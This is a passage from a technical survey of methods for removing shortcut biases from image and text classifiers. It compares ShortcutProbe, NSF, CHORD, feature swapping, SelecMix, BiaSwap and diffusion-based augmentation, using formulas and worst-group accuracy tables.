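Zheng and colleagues used half of the validation set for this and the other half to choose the settings by the accuracy of the worst *class*, which requires no group labels. They also selected the samples the network was most confident about. When they used training images instead of held-out ones, accuracy on Waterbirds barely improved because the network made too few mistakes on the training images.

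Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 83.4%, 11 points above DFR with class labels alone. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with groups defined by race and sex, ERM scored 22.0%, class-label DFR 72.7% and *ShortcutProbe* 75.0%, so nearly all of the improvement over ERM came from ordinary retraining. Part of the remaining gain may not come from finding the shortcut, because even randomly chosen directions improved on retraining without the shortcut term.

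Last-layer retraining cannot recover a target attribute that the features do not contain. Gradient starvation predicts that the network never learns the target properly, but the networks in the *ShortcutProbe* experiments were pretrained on large general datasets, so they probably had useful features for birds and faces before the biased training began. A network trained from scratch on coloured digits starts without such features.

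### Finding conflicting samples by position in feature space

Some methods use a sample's position relative to the rest of its class, rather than mistakes or losses. *Debiasify*, by Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, clusters the samples of each class by their features in an early layer and treats each cluster as a possible value of the bias attribute. They chose an early layer after testing a network trained on another facial attribute, where gender generally became harder for a linear classifier to predict with depth. (This does not directly contradict the DeNetDM study, which compared whole networks of different depths.)

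*Debiasify* does not up-weight the small clusters. It adds a penalty that pulls the early features of every cluster towards the deep features of the whole class:

$$\sum_y\sum_k D^2\big(P_y,\,P_{k,y}\big)$$

Here $P_{k,y}$ is the distribution of cluster $k$ in class $y$, $P_y$ is the distribution of the class in a deep layer, and $D$ is *maximum mean discrepancy*, a kernel distance closely related to HSIC. The effect resembles a conditional independence penalty with inferred bias labels.

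Bayasi and colleagues report 59.2% worst-group accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, with skin tone as the bias. This is 3.1 points above the next best method. On Waterbirds, their method beats group DRO by 2.5 points. The number of clusters depends on a variance threshold, which they chose by a separate search for each dataset.

The method in *Let Samples Speak*, called NSF, uses distances to class averages. Let $C_y$ be the average feature vector, or *centroid*, of class $y$. For two classes, the method computes

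$$d(x)=\lVert x-C_y\rVert^2-\lVert x-C_{-y}\rVert^2$$

and treats a sample as conflicting if $d(x)>0$, which means that it lies closer to the other class than to its own.

The justification comes from a model in which the features are $x=[Ba,\,y,\,\delta]$. The label $y$ and the bias attribute $a$ are both $\pm1$ and agree with probability $\rho$, $B$ is the strength of the bias, and $\delta$ is noise. The centroid of class $y$ is $[(2\rho-1)By,\;y,\;0]$, and the distance simplifies to

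$$d(x)=-4\big[1+(2\rho-1)B^2\,ay\big]$$

For an aligned sample $ay=1$, so $d$ is negative. For a conflicting sample $ay=-1$, and $d$ is positive exactly when $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$. When this condition holds, the method identifies every sample correctly. The condition has the same form as the one Fazla and Hashemi derived for the early loss, with $B^2$ as the strength of the bias and 1 as the strength of the target, although *Let Samples Speak* presents the method as an alternative to assuming that biases are simple. The early loss and $d$ both give a weaker signal when the bias is weak, and the paper acknowledges this limit for NSF.

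The remaining steps also leave the feature extractor unchanged:

1. In each class, average the centroids of the two sets with equal weight. In the model this gives $[0,y,0]$, the centroid that unbiased data would have.
2. Learn one scaling factor and one offset per feature, shared by all classes, that move the samples towards these corrected centroids. In the model, the best solution sets the bias and the noise to zero and leaves the target alone.
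3. Train a new last layer on the transformed features, drawing equally from the aligned set and from those conflicting samples that the transformation has moved back to their own class.

Both parts contribute to worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the transformation alone gave 87.9%, balanced sampling alone gave 86.9%, and the combination gave 91.4%.

A single feature space can be misleading, since a sample may lie far from its centroid because of an unusual pose rather than its background. CHORD, introduced in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extends NSF with features from other networks, on the assumption that a bias that is hard to see in one network's features may be clearer in another's. For images, it adds features from six pretrained encoders, including CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. It also adds a rescaled version of the original features.

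CHORD splits each class by relative distance in each of these spaces. For each split, it then learns a transformation of the features of the network being de-biased that reduces the difference between the two sets. A sample counts as conflicting only if it was closer to another class in the original features and is closer to its own class after the transformation. This check should also reject many mislabelled samples, because removing the background from a landbird does not make it resemble a waterbird. Samples that pass for several splits tend to receive more weight when CHORD retrains the last layer. CHORD does not use the additional encoders after training.

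The table compares worst-group accuracy. The figures for DFR with group labels and for group DRO are those that Li and colleagues list.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| DFR, class labels only | none | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
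| ShortcutProbe | none | 90.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% | 79.9% |
| NSF | none | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| CHORD | none | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

All four methods without group labels still fit the last layer to validation data with class labels. JTT's published scores depend on group labels in the validation set, although *Let Samples Speak* lists it among the methods that use no group labels.

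The scores in the Waterbirds column are weak evidence of a method's ability to find a bias, since retraining on that balanced validation set already gives 90.3%. NSF's theory also does not cover this setting, because balanced data has $\rho=0.5$ and the condition $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$ then cannot hold for any strength of bias. The CivilComments column is hard to interpret because DFR scores 6.5 points higher without group labels than with them, which suggests that the papers trained or tested it differently.

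CelebA is the most informative column, because its validation set is biased like its training set. CHORD scores 17 points higher there than DFR with class labels and matches group DRO. The other encoders account for part of this gain. With the original features alone, the method scored 84.3%, and adding any one of the six encoders raised the score by at least 2 points. When Li and colleagues replaced all six splits with random ones of the same size, the score fell to 75.3%. CHORD therefore needs no bias labels but depends on networks trained on much larger and more varied data.

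CHORD also improved results for biases that nobody had specified in advance. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on CREMA-D, a dataset of recordings of actors expressing six emotions, and tested it with groups defined by sex, race, age (split in two different ways), and sex combined with race. Worst-group accuracy rose for all five groupings, from an average of 59.6% to 67.0%. Group DRO, trained with the matching group labels for each test, averaged 59.2%, but Li and colleagues had not tuned it.

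## Augmentation by swapping features and mixing samples

Up-weighting changes how much each training sample counts, but it adds no new samples. Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting samples contains about 49 threes in an unusual colour, and the network learns from the same 49 shapes however large their weights are. Augmentation methods create new conflicting samples by combining parts of existing samples.

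### Why repetition does not replace variety

Lee and colleagues tested how much variety matters in their 2021 paper on feature augmentation. They trained networks on batches of 256 images, of which either 128 or 2 were conflicting. They drew the conflicting images from a dataset that contained either 5% of them (2,449 digits or 2,242 photographs) or 1% (491 digits or 442 photographs). The table gives unbiased accuracy, averaged over three runs.

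| Pool of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the 5% dataset | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |
| from the 1% dataset | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| from the 5% dataset | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| from the 1% dataset | 1% | 49.91% | 23.98% |

Two conflicting digits per batch from the large pool gave better results than 128 per batch from the small pool of 491. With 128 per batch, each digit in the small pool appears about 56 times in every 55,000 training images. With two per batch, each digit in the large pool appears about once in every 330,000.

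Repeating an image has the same effect as giving it a larger weight, and a large network can memorise it. If none of the 49 unusually coloured threes is slanted, repeating them cannot teach the network to recognise a slanted three without relying on colour. The training set contains slanted threes in the usual colour, but the network already classifies these correctly by colour, so they contribute little to the gradient.

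Repeating the small pool still helps, since raising the conflicting share of each batch from 1% to 50% added 17 points on the digits and 9 on the photographs. The experiment used only real images, so it does not show that artificial variety works equally well. But the aligned samples may be a source of more variety, since the 1% dataset also contains 54,509 aligned digits in all kinds of handwriting.

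### Swapping bias features between images

Lee and colleagues built on this result with *disentangled feature augmentation*, which later papers call DFA or DisEnt. The method is designed to store an image's target attribute and bias attribute in two separate vectors. It then combines the target vector of one image with the bias vector of another.

A target encoder $E_t$ turns the image $x$ into features $z_t$, and a bias encoder $E_b$ turns it into features $z_b$. Two linear classifiers, $C_t$ and $C_b$, both receive the joined vector $z=[z_t;z_b]$ and predict the label $y$. As in *Learning from Failure* (LfF), the bias branch trains with GCE and the target branch with cross-entropy multiplied by the relative difficulty weight $W$:

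$$L_{\text{dis}}=W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_t(z),y)+\lambda_{\text{dis}}\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z),y)$$

Because both classifiers take both halves of $z$ as input, the loss of $C_t$ would otherwise also train the bias encoder to recognise shapes. The algorithm blocks this gradient, so the loss of $C_t$ changes only the target encoder and $C_t$. It also blocks the gradient from $C_b$ to the target encoder.

The augmentation shuffles the bias vectors within each batch. If $\tilde z_b$ comes from an image with the label $\tilde y$, the new vector is $z_{\text{swap}}=[z_t;\tilde z_b]$, and its loss is

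$$L_{\text{swap}}=W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_t(z_{\text{swap}}),y)+\lambda_{\text{swap}_b}\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}),\tilde y)$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_{\text{swap}}L_{\text{swap}}$.

Suppose a batch contains a red 3 and a blue 7, and these are the usual colours of both digits:

1. The encoders produce "shape of a 3" and "red" from one image, and "shape of a 7" and "blue" from the other.
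2. The shuffle exchanges the colours, which gives the vectors [shape of a 3; blue] and [shape of a 7; red].
3. For [shape of a 3; blue], $C_t$ has to answer 3, the label of the image that supplied the shape. $C_b$ has to answer 7, the label of the image that supplied the colour.

Neither image conflicts with the bias, but the combined vector serves as an example of a blue 3, and the method never produces an image of one.

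In a batch of 256 digits with 1% conflicting samples, only two or three images conflict with the bias. After the shuffle, about 230 of the vectors combine a shape with a colour that is typical of a different digit. With two classes, only half of the vectors do, because the other images receive a bias vector from their own class.

$L_{\text{swap}}$ weights each of these vectors by the weight of its original image, which is small for most aligned images. With the weights from the earlier LfF example, aligned images would still supply about three quarters of the total weight. With the more confident biased model from that example, their share would be only about 3%, and their variety would have little effect on the target branch.

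The swap starts only after 10,000 training steps. Before then, the two encoders have not separated colour from shape, and a swapped "colour" vector may still contain much of the other digit's shape. At test time, $C_t$ classifies an image from its own two vectors.

### How much the swap adds

In the 2021 experiments, feature swapping beat LfF in every setting. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) and *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) report reruns of both methods. The last three columns of the table show feature swapping's lead over LfF, in percentage points, in each set of experiments. The 2021 BFFHQ results cover only bias-conflicting faces.

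| Dataset and conflicting share | Ordinary training | LfF | Feature swapping | Lead, 2021 | Lead, *Revisiting* | Lead, *SelecMix* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 65.2% | +12.7 | +4.9 | +3.5 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% | +19.8 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% | +13.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% | +9.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
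| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.0% | +1.4 | – | +0.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% | +3.4 | – | +0.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% | +1.9 | – | +1.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% | +0.9 | – | −1.7 |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% | +1.7 | −3.1 | −4.0 |

Feature swapping's large lead over LfF on the digits mostly disappeared in the two later experiments, because LfF scored much higher. With 0.5% conflicting samples, LfF reached about 64% in both, close to the figure Nam and colleagues originally reported. On faces, feature swapping fell behind LfF. The method clearly improves on ordinary training on these three datasets, but the evidence that swapping improves on weighting alone is weak.

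An ablation by Lee and colleagues supports the swap more strongly. They added the parts of the method one at a time, with conflicting samples making up 1% of the first two datasets and 0.5% of BFFHQ.

| Version | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.1% | 25.8% | 56.9% |
| Two branches, no swap | 74.0% | 27.7% | 59.4% |
| Swap from the first step | 72.3% | 32.8% | 61.3% |
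| Swap after 10,000 steps | 81.7% | 36.5% | 63.9% |

(For the last version on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the published ablation gives 52.3%. The main results give 36.5% for the same setting, and the table above uses that figure.)

Delaying the swap helped on all three datasets. Lee and colleagues write that swapping from the beginning makes performance worse, but this happened only on the digits, where the drop of 1.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs. On the other two datasets, swapping from the beginning was still better than not swapping.

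Lee and colleagues set the method's three loss weights differently for each dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they also varied the weights according to the share of conflicting samples, which a developer without bias labels would not know.

### SelecMix: mixing pairs that contradict the bias

Hwang and colleagues avoid the need for two clean vectors by mixing the images themselves. Their starting point is *mixup*, a standard augmentation that averages two training images and their labels:

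$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda=0.7$, a mixture of an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 contains 70% of the 3's brightness and 30% of the 7's, and its label is 70% "3" and 30% "7".

Mixup with random pairs does not remove a bias. When 1% of samples conflict with the bias, 98% of random pairs contain only aligned samples. Mixing a red 3 with a blue 7, for example, mixes the colours in the same proportions as the labels, so colour predicts the mixed label as well as shape does.

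*SelecMix* mixes only *contradicting pairs*, of which there are two kinds:

- *Same label, different bias*, such as a red 3 and a blue 3.
- *Different labels, same bias*, such as a red 3 and a red 7.

If each digit has its own typical colour, two 3s of different colours cannot both have the colour typical of 3, and two different digits of the same colour cannot both have their typical colours. Every such pair therefore contains at least one conflicting sample.

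To find these pairs without bias labels, SelecMix trains an auxiliary network that places images with similar *bias* close together. The network gives each image $i$ a vector $z_i$ of length 1. For a pair of images in the same batch it computes

$$p_{ik}=\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_j/\tau)}$$

which is high if $k$ is closer to $i$ than the other images are. A standard *contrastive* loss would raise $p_{ik}$ for all pairs with the same label. Early in training this groups images by the bias, because the bias is easier to learn, but later the network also pulls red and blue 3s together. Hwang and colleagues therefore weight each pair by its current closeness:

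$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GSC}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{k\in P_i}\hat p_{ik}^{\,q}\,\log p_{ik}$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of other images with the same label as $i$, and $\hat p_{ik}$ equals $p_{ik}$ but passes no gradient. The factor weights pairs the way GCE weights single samples. With the published settings $\tau=0.2$ and $q=0.7$, a pair of 3s with similarity 0.9 gets about 16 times the weight of a pair with similarity 0.1. Training therefore pulls red 3s together but leaves them apart from blue 3s.

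The main network and the auxiliary network train at the same time. For each batch, SelecMix chooses one of the two kinds of pair at random, then does the following for every image $x_i$:

1. For a pair with the same label, it finds the image $x_k$ that is *least* similar to $x_i$ among those with the same label. For a pair with different labels, it finds the *most* similar image among those with another label.
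2. It draws $\lambda$ and replaces it with $1-\lambda$ if it is above one half, so that $x_k$ always supplies most of the mixture (75% on average).
3. It trains the main network on $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_k$ with the label $y_k$ alone.

The label rule matters when the two samples have different labels. Suppose $x_i$ is a red 3, which is aligned, and $x_k$ is a red 7, which is conflicting. The mixture is a red 7 with a faint 3 over it. SelecMix labels it "7", whereas ordinary mixup would label it partly "3" and again reward the network for predicting "3" from red.

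Hwang and colleagues tested this rule against LISA, an earlier method that mixes the same kinds of pair but also mixes the labels. Both methods used true bias labels to choose the pairs. SelecMix scored 1.5 to 9.8 points higher with both kinds of pair in all nine settings.

With 1% conflicting samples and a batch of 256 digits, a red 3 shares its batch with a 3 of another colour less than a quarter of the time. Otherwise SelecMix mixes it with another red 3, which does little harm. But when a blue 3 is present, it becomes the partner of nearly all the 25 or so other 3s. SelecMix therefore strongly up-weights the rare sample, with a different faint shape overlaid on each copy.

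### Results, including wrong labels

The table gives the results of Hwang and colleagues. Those for BFFHQ cover only conflicting faces.

| Dataset and conflicting share | Ordinary training | Ordinary mixup | Feature swapping | SelecMix | SelecMix with LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.7% | 36.9% | 67.4% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 50.5% | 46.2% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.8% |
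| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.1% | 76.3% | 89.9% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% | 30.0% | 38.1% | 39.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 33.8% | 41.9% | 43.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 49.2% | 54.0% | 57.0% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 56.2% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 71.6% | 70.8% |

SelecMix is more accurate than feature swapping by 2 to 3 points on the digits and by 5 to 10 on the other datasets. Ordinary mixup improved accuracy little or not at all and often lowered it, so the choice of which pairs to mix is essential. All these comparisons use the best test accuracy reached during training, which makes the results optimistic for every method.

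Which kind of pair helps more depends on the dataset. With 1% conflicting samples, pairs with the same label gave 74.6% on the digits and pairs with different labels gave 81.9%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, pairs with the same label did better, at 41.4% compared with 37.7%. Using both kinds was best or nearly best in every case.

Choosing pairs with the auxiliary network worked about as well as choosing them with true bias labels. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting samples, SelecMix combined with LfF scored 43.7% with its own similarity measure and 43.4% with true labels. When Hwang and colleagues instead measured similarity using a network trained with GCE, the best version scored 40.8%.

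The SelecMix paper also tests the method with between 0.5% and 5% of the training labels replaced with random ones, on coloured digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting samples. SelecMix stayed more accurate than the methods it was compared with. The paper suggests this is because mixup is known to make training more robust. The way SelecMix chooses pairs does not protect against wrong labels, however. The auxiliary network cannot distinguish a red 3 wrongly labelled "7" from the red 7 it should find, so SelecMix will choose the mislabelled 3 as a partner for many correctly labelled 3s and give the mixtures the wrong label.

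### Is the benefit due to the mixing?

SelecMix also up-weights conflicting samples, so its success does not prove that mixed images are useful. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, tested whether mixing helps in simpler methods that use known labels for the background or another attribute to choose pairs. They selected the same pairs but added the two images to the batch unmixed.

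On Waterbirds, the best rule pairs a landbird with a waterbird on the same background. Each pair adds one bird of each class to that background, so the background stops predicting the class even without mixing the images. Training on the unmixed pairs did as well as the best version with mixing, and neither beat drawing equally from the four groups. On CivilComments, the best rule worked better without mixing. On a set of yearbook portraits, however, mixing pairs of the same class helped more than the choice of samples could explain.

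Teney and colleagues did not test SelecMix. They expect resampling to play a part in such methods, but say this needs further investigation. In the experiment on variety, Lee and colleagues used the small pool and filled half of each batch with true conflicting samples, reaching 67.2% on the digits and 33.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. SelecMix reached 83.6% and 41.9% at the same 1% share, without bias labels. Ordinary training scored about the same in both papers, so mixing probably adds something beyond resampling on these datasets, although the two teams trained their networks differently.

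### Learning how to mix

*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) first divides the training set into samples that are probably bias-aligned and samples that are probably bias-conflicting, then mixes pairs of samples, one from each part.

The simpler of their two ways to divide the data uses the errors of an early-stopped network, as JTT does, but stops at a chosen training accuracy, such as 85%, instead of a chosen epoch. The other uses the history of predictions. Every five epochs, it lowers the weight of each sample that the network has often misclassified:

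$$c_i\leftarrow c_i-\left(1-\frac{n_i+1}{5}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of those epochs in which the network classified sample $i$ correctly, and the result stays between 0 and 1. A sample the network got right once loses 0.6, while one it got right four times loses nothing. Hard samples therefore become harder to learn, much as in *Echoes*. Samples the network never classifies correctly form the conflicting part.

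A small network takes the features of both images and sets the shape of the distribution from which $\lambda$ is sampled. It is trained to make the mixture as difficult as possible for the classifier, while the classifier is trained to classify the mixture correctly. An additional penalty makes the conflicting image dominate the mixture. Unlike SelecMix, the method also mixes the labels.

Morerio and colleagues report 50.8% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting samples, and list SelecMix at 41.9%. The comparison is unfair because their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, their scores for ordinary training and LfF come from a version of the dataset with different kinds of image damage, and they list the weaker of the two SelecMix versions. Using the learned distribution instead of a fixed one raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 points across four datasets.

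Another of their tests, with fixed mixing, indicates how much the aligned images help. At 1% conflicting samples, mixing an aligned image with a conflicting one gave 50.9%, and mixing two conflicting images gave 48.4%. Across all four bias levels, using an aligned image added only 2 to 4 points. Most of the method's benefit seems to come from emphasising and varying the conflicting samples, and much less from the variety of the aligned ones.

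### When bias and target stay entangled

Both swapping and mixing depend on an estimate of what is bias and what is target. In feature swapping, a poor estimate can do damage in two ways. If the target vector of a red 3 still contains "red", the colour stays with it after the bias vectors are swapped, and red continues to predict "3". If the bias vector of a 7 contains part of the 7's shape, combining it with the target vector of a 3 produces a vector that is labelled "3" but includes evidence for a 7. The classifier then learns to ignore evidence it needs to recognise a 7.

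SelecMix is less exposed because it does not have to split an image. But if its auxiliary network groups images by shape, the "most similar image with another label" for a 1 may be a 7 with a similar shape rather than a digit of the same colour. Hwang and colleagues warn that their method could even increase reliance on the bias if the bias is not easier to learn than the target.

Morerio and colleagues measured how much a poor division worsens their method's results by replacing their estimated division on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the true one and with a random one.

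| Conflicting share | True division | Prediction history | Single prediction | Random division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.3% | 64.6% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 40.4% |
| 1% | 54.7% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% |
| 0.5% | 49.0% | 43.7% | 42.5% | 21.5% |

The difference between a true and a random division grows from 16 to 27.5 points as conflicting samples become rarer. The estimated divisions also fall further behind the true one, so the method loses the most performance in the settings that most need de-biasing.

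The clearest evidence that feature swapping separates attributes poorly comes from faces. Lee and colleagues exchanged the bias vectors of test images and checked whether each branch still recognised its own attribute. On coloured digits, the target branch's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, and the bias branch still identified the colour 94.3% of the time. On the face dataset BFFHQ, the target branch was equally stable, but the bias branch recognised gender only 49.0% of the time before the exchange and 51.6% after it, which is about chance level for two classes. The target branch's stable accuracy on faces therefore does not show that the method separated age from gender. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult when conflicting samples are so rare and complex attributes such as age and gender are strongly correlated.

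One cause is that the bias branch also trains on the conflicting samples and learns something about the target from them. BiasEnsemble, the method in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, removes these samples from the bias branch's training data. It trains five networks with GCE for 1,000 steps each and discards a sample if at least three of them give its label a probability below 99%. It needs several networks because one may recognise gender mainly by the lips and another by the hair.

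This raised the accuracy of feature swapping in all twelve settings tested, by as much as 15 points. On photographs of dogs and cats with fur colour as the bias and 1% conflicting samples, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 80.7%. The same change also improved LfF, which does not swap features. Afterwards the two methods were within two points of each other in every setting, so better separation accounted for the large gains and swapping added very little.

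The weakness can make a classifier perform worse than it would with ordinary training. Hwang and colleagues tested four combinations of age, gender and race on UTKFace, a collection of portraits. Feature swapping scored 4 to 8 points below ordinary training, and LfF scored 6 to 11 points below. SelecMix scored up to 3 points above ordinary training, but the gain was less than one point in three of the four cases. In these tests, the loss on SelecMix's mixtures had a tenth of the weight of the ordinary loss, which limits the harm from a badly chosen pair.

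Two recent methods try to identify the bias more explicitly before removing it. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, look for it among concepts extracted with an image-generating model. They then keep target and bias in separate branches and use projections to remove the bias from the target features. *BiasEdit* (2026) argues that mixed samples are often unrealistic and keep much of the bias, because most methods never detect or change the bias attribute directly. It instead edits that attribute in the picture, following a written instruction.

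## Augmentation by generating new images

Other augmentation methods try to create realistic pictures that keep the class and change the bias, such as the same duck with a forest behind it instead of a lake, rather than mixing photographs. If each class appears equally often with each value of the bias attribute in the enlarged training set, the attribute no longer predicts the label, and the shortcut no longer lowers the training loss. Waterbirds would need about 4,300 new pictures to reach this balance, almost as many as it already has.

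Making such a picture requires knowing which attribute to change and what the picture should look like afterwards. A developer can supply part of this information, but most of the methods below take it from the few conflicting samples or from models trained on other data.

### Repainting images when the bias is texture

Stylized ImageNet suits a developer who already knows that the bias is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin and classified it with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its three most likely classes was a kind of cat.

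To weaken the bias, they repainted the training images with *style transfer*. The technique they used, adaptive instance normalisation, works on the features $u$ of the photograph and $v$ of a style picture:

$$\text{AdaIN}(u,v)=\sigma(v)\,\frac{u-\mu(u)}{\sigma(u)}+\mu(v)$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature, taken over the whole image, describe texture but not where things are. The formula replaces the photograph's means and standard deviations with those of the style image, and a decoder turns the result into a new image. The new image keeps the photograph's label but has the texture of an unrelated image, so texture no longer predicts the class.

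Geirhos and colleagues trained the same type of network on these images, and it learned to rely on shape. However, further training on ordinary photographs reversed this change. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) tests networks on pictures whose shape and texture indicate different classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images followed the shape in 81.4% of cases, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet it followed the texture in 79.7%.

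Bahng and colleagues compared training on stylized images with ordinary training on their nine-class version of ImageNet. Stylizing gave the best accuracy on artificially damaged images, 61.1%, but lowered accuracy on the texture-balanced measure from 88.8% to 86.6% and left accuracy on ImageNet-A almost unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary validation images also fell by 2.4 points, so the drop on the texture-balanced measure looks like a general loss of accuracy rather than a stronger reliance on texture.

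Bahng and colleagues also warn that a generator designed for one type of bias may target the wrong bias or produce unrealistic images. *BiaSwap* shows both problems by applying stylization to datasets with other biases. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.8% on coloured digits and from 74.9% to 69.9% on faces. Stylizing a face changes its texture but leaves the gender recognisable, while stylizing a digit can destroy its shape.

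### BiaSwap: borrowing the bias from a conflicting image

The method in *BiaSwap* takes the bias from the data, on the assumption that a network learns it early. It has three stages:

1. Train a biased network with GCE, as in *Learning from Failure* (LfF), and use it to divide the training set into aligned and conflicting images.
2. Train an image generator to combine the content of an aligned image with the style of a conflicting one.
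3. Add the generated images to the training set and train a new classifier in the ordinary way.

The division uses a score that compares whether the biased network is right with how confident it is:

$$s(x)=\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y=y]-\max_k p_k\,\big|$$

The first term is 1 if the predicted class $\hat y$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\max_k p_k$ is the network's highest predicted probability. The score is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and close to 1 for a confident wrong one. Images that score above the average count as conflicting. On the BFFHQ faces the average was 0.008, so the conflicting images were all the misclassified faces and those classified correctly with less than 99.2% confidence.

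The generator is a *swapping autoencoder*, which encodes an image as separate content and style features and can rebuild an image from them. During training, a discriminator compares small patches of the new image with patches of the conflicting image, and the generator learns to make their styles match. Patches from random places would transfer the overall style. BiaSwap instead samples them from where the biased network finds its evidence, using a *class activation map*:

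$$I_c(r)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(r),\qquad P(r)\propto e^{I_c(r)/\tau}$$

Here $f_k(r)$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $r$, $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature in the network's output for class $c$, and $P(r)$ is the probability of choosing a patch there. The constant $\tau=10$ keeps the method from choosing the same patch every time.

In one example, the generator combines an image of a young woman with one of a young man and produces a young man with the woman's smile and sunglasses. An older woman would also be a conflicting sample, but applying her style would not change the young woman's gender.

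The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images for the first four rows and on conflicting images for the last two. Using ReBias requires knowing the type of bias in advance.

| Dataset | Aligned training images | Ordinary training | ReBias | LfF | BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 79.5% | 96.3% | 84.7% | 90.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 32.7% | 62.8% | 61.6% | 85.8% |
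| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 35.7% | 45.5% | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 23.1% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 29.1% |
| BFFHQ | 99% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| BAR | 100% | 49.6% | 39.3% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

BiaSwap's accuracy on coloured digits hardly depends on how rare the conflicting digits are. Feature swapping was meant to achieve this, since it needs only colours from the conflicting digits and gets the variety of shapes from the aligned ones. The gains on the other datasets are much smaller, and the results do not include the variation between runs.

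BiaSwap also preserves accuracy on aligned images better than LfF does. On aligned faces it scored 99.1%, compared with 59.9% for LfF.

When the division was removed in an ablation, accuracy fell to 43.0% on coloured digits and 45.0% on conflicting faces, below ordinary training in both cases. Without the division, most pairs consist of two aligned images, and swapping their styles produces another aligned image. Even in the full method, the division was fairly poor on faces, with recall averaging 70.6% over the two parts, compared with 50% for a random division. Choosing patches by activation map added 7.7 points on faces but only 1.9 on digits, where colour is easy to transfer.

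### Diffusing DeBias: generating more of the bias

A generator trained on biased data tends to reproduce the bias. *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to generate *aligned* images, which it uses to train the biased model that finds conflicting samples. It does not train the final classifier on them.

Their generator is a *diffusion model*. Training adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over 1,000 steps. The network receives the class label $y$ in most training steps and no label in the rest, so it can predict the noise in both ways. The method combines the two predictions:

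$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t,y)+w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and the bracketed term is the change in the prediction due to the label. A positive $w$ exaggerates this change. If most waterbirds in the training set have water behind them, the label "waterbird" makes water more likely, so exaggerating the label's effect should exaggerate the bias.

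Ciranni and colleagues train the diffusion model from scratch on the biased dataset and generate 1,000 images per class. They then train a classifier, the *bias amplifier*, on only these images and apply it to the real training set. Other biased models fail by memorising the labels of the exceptions, which the amplifier cannot do because it never trains on the real images. Using held-out predictions also prevents this memorisation and takes less computation, but the biased model still learns from other real exceptions.

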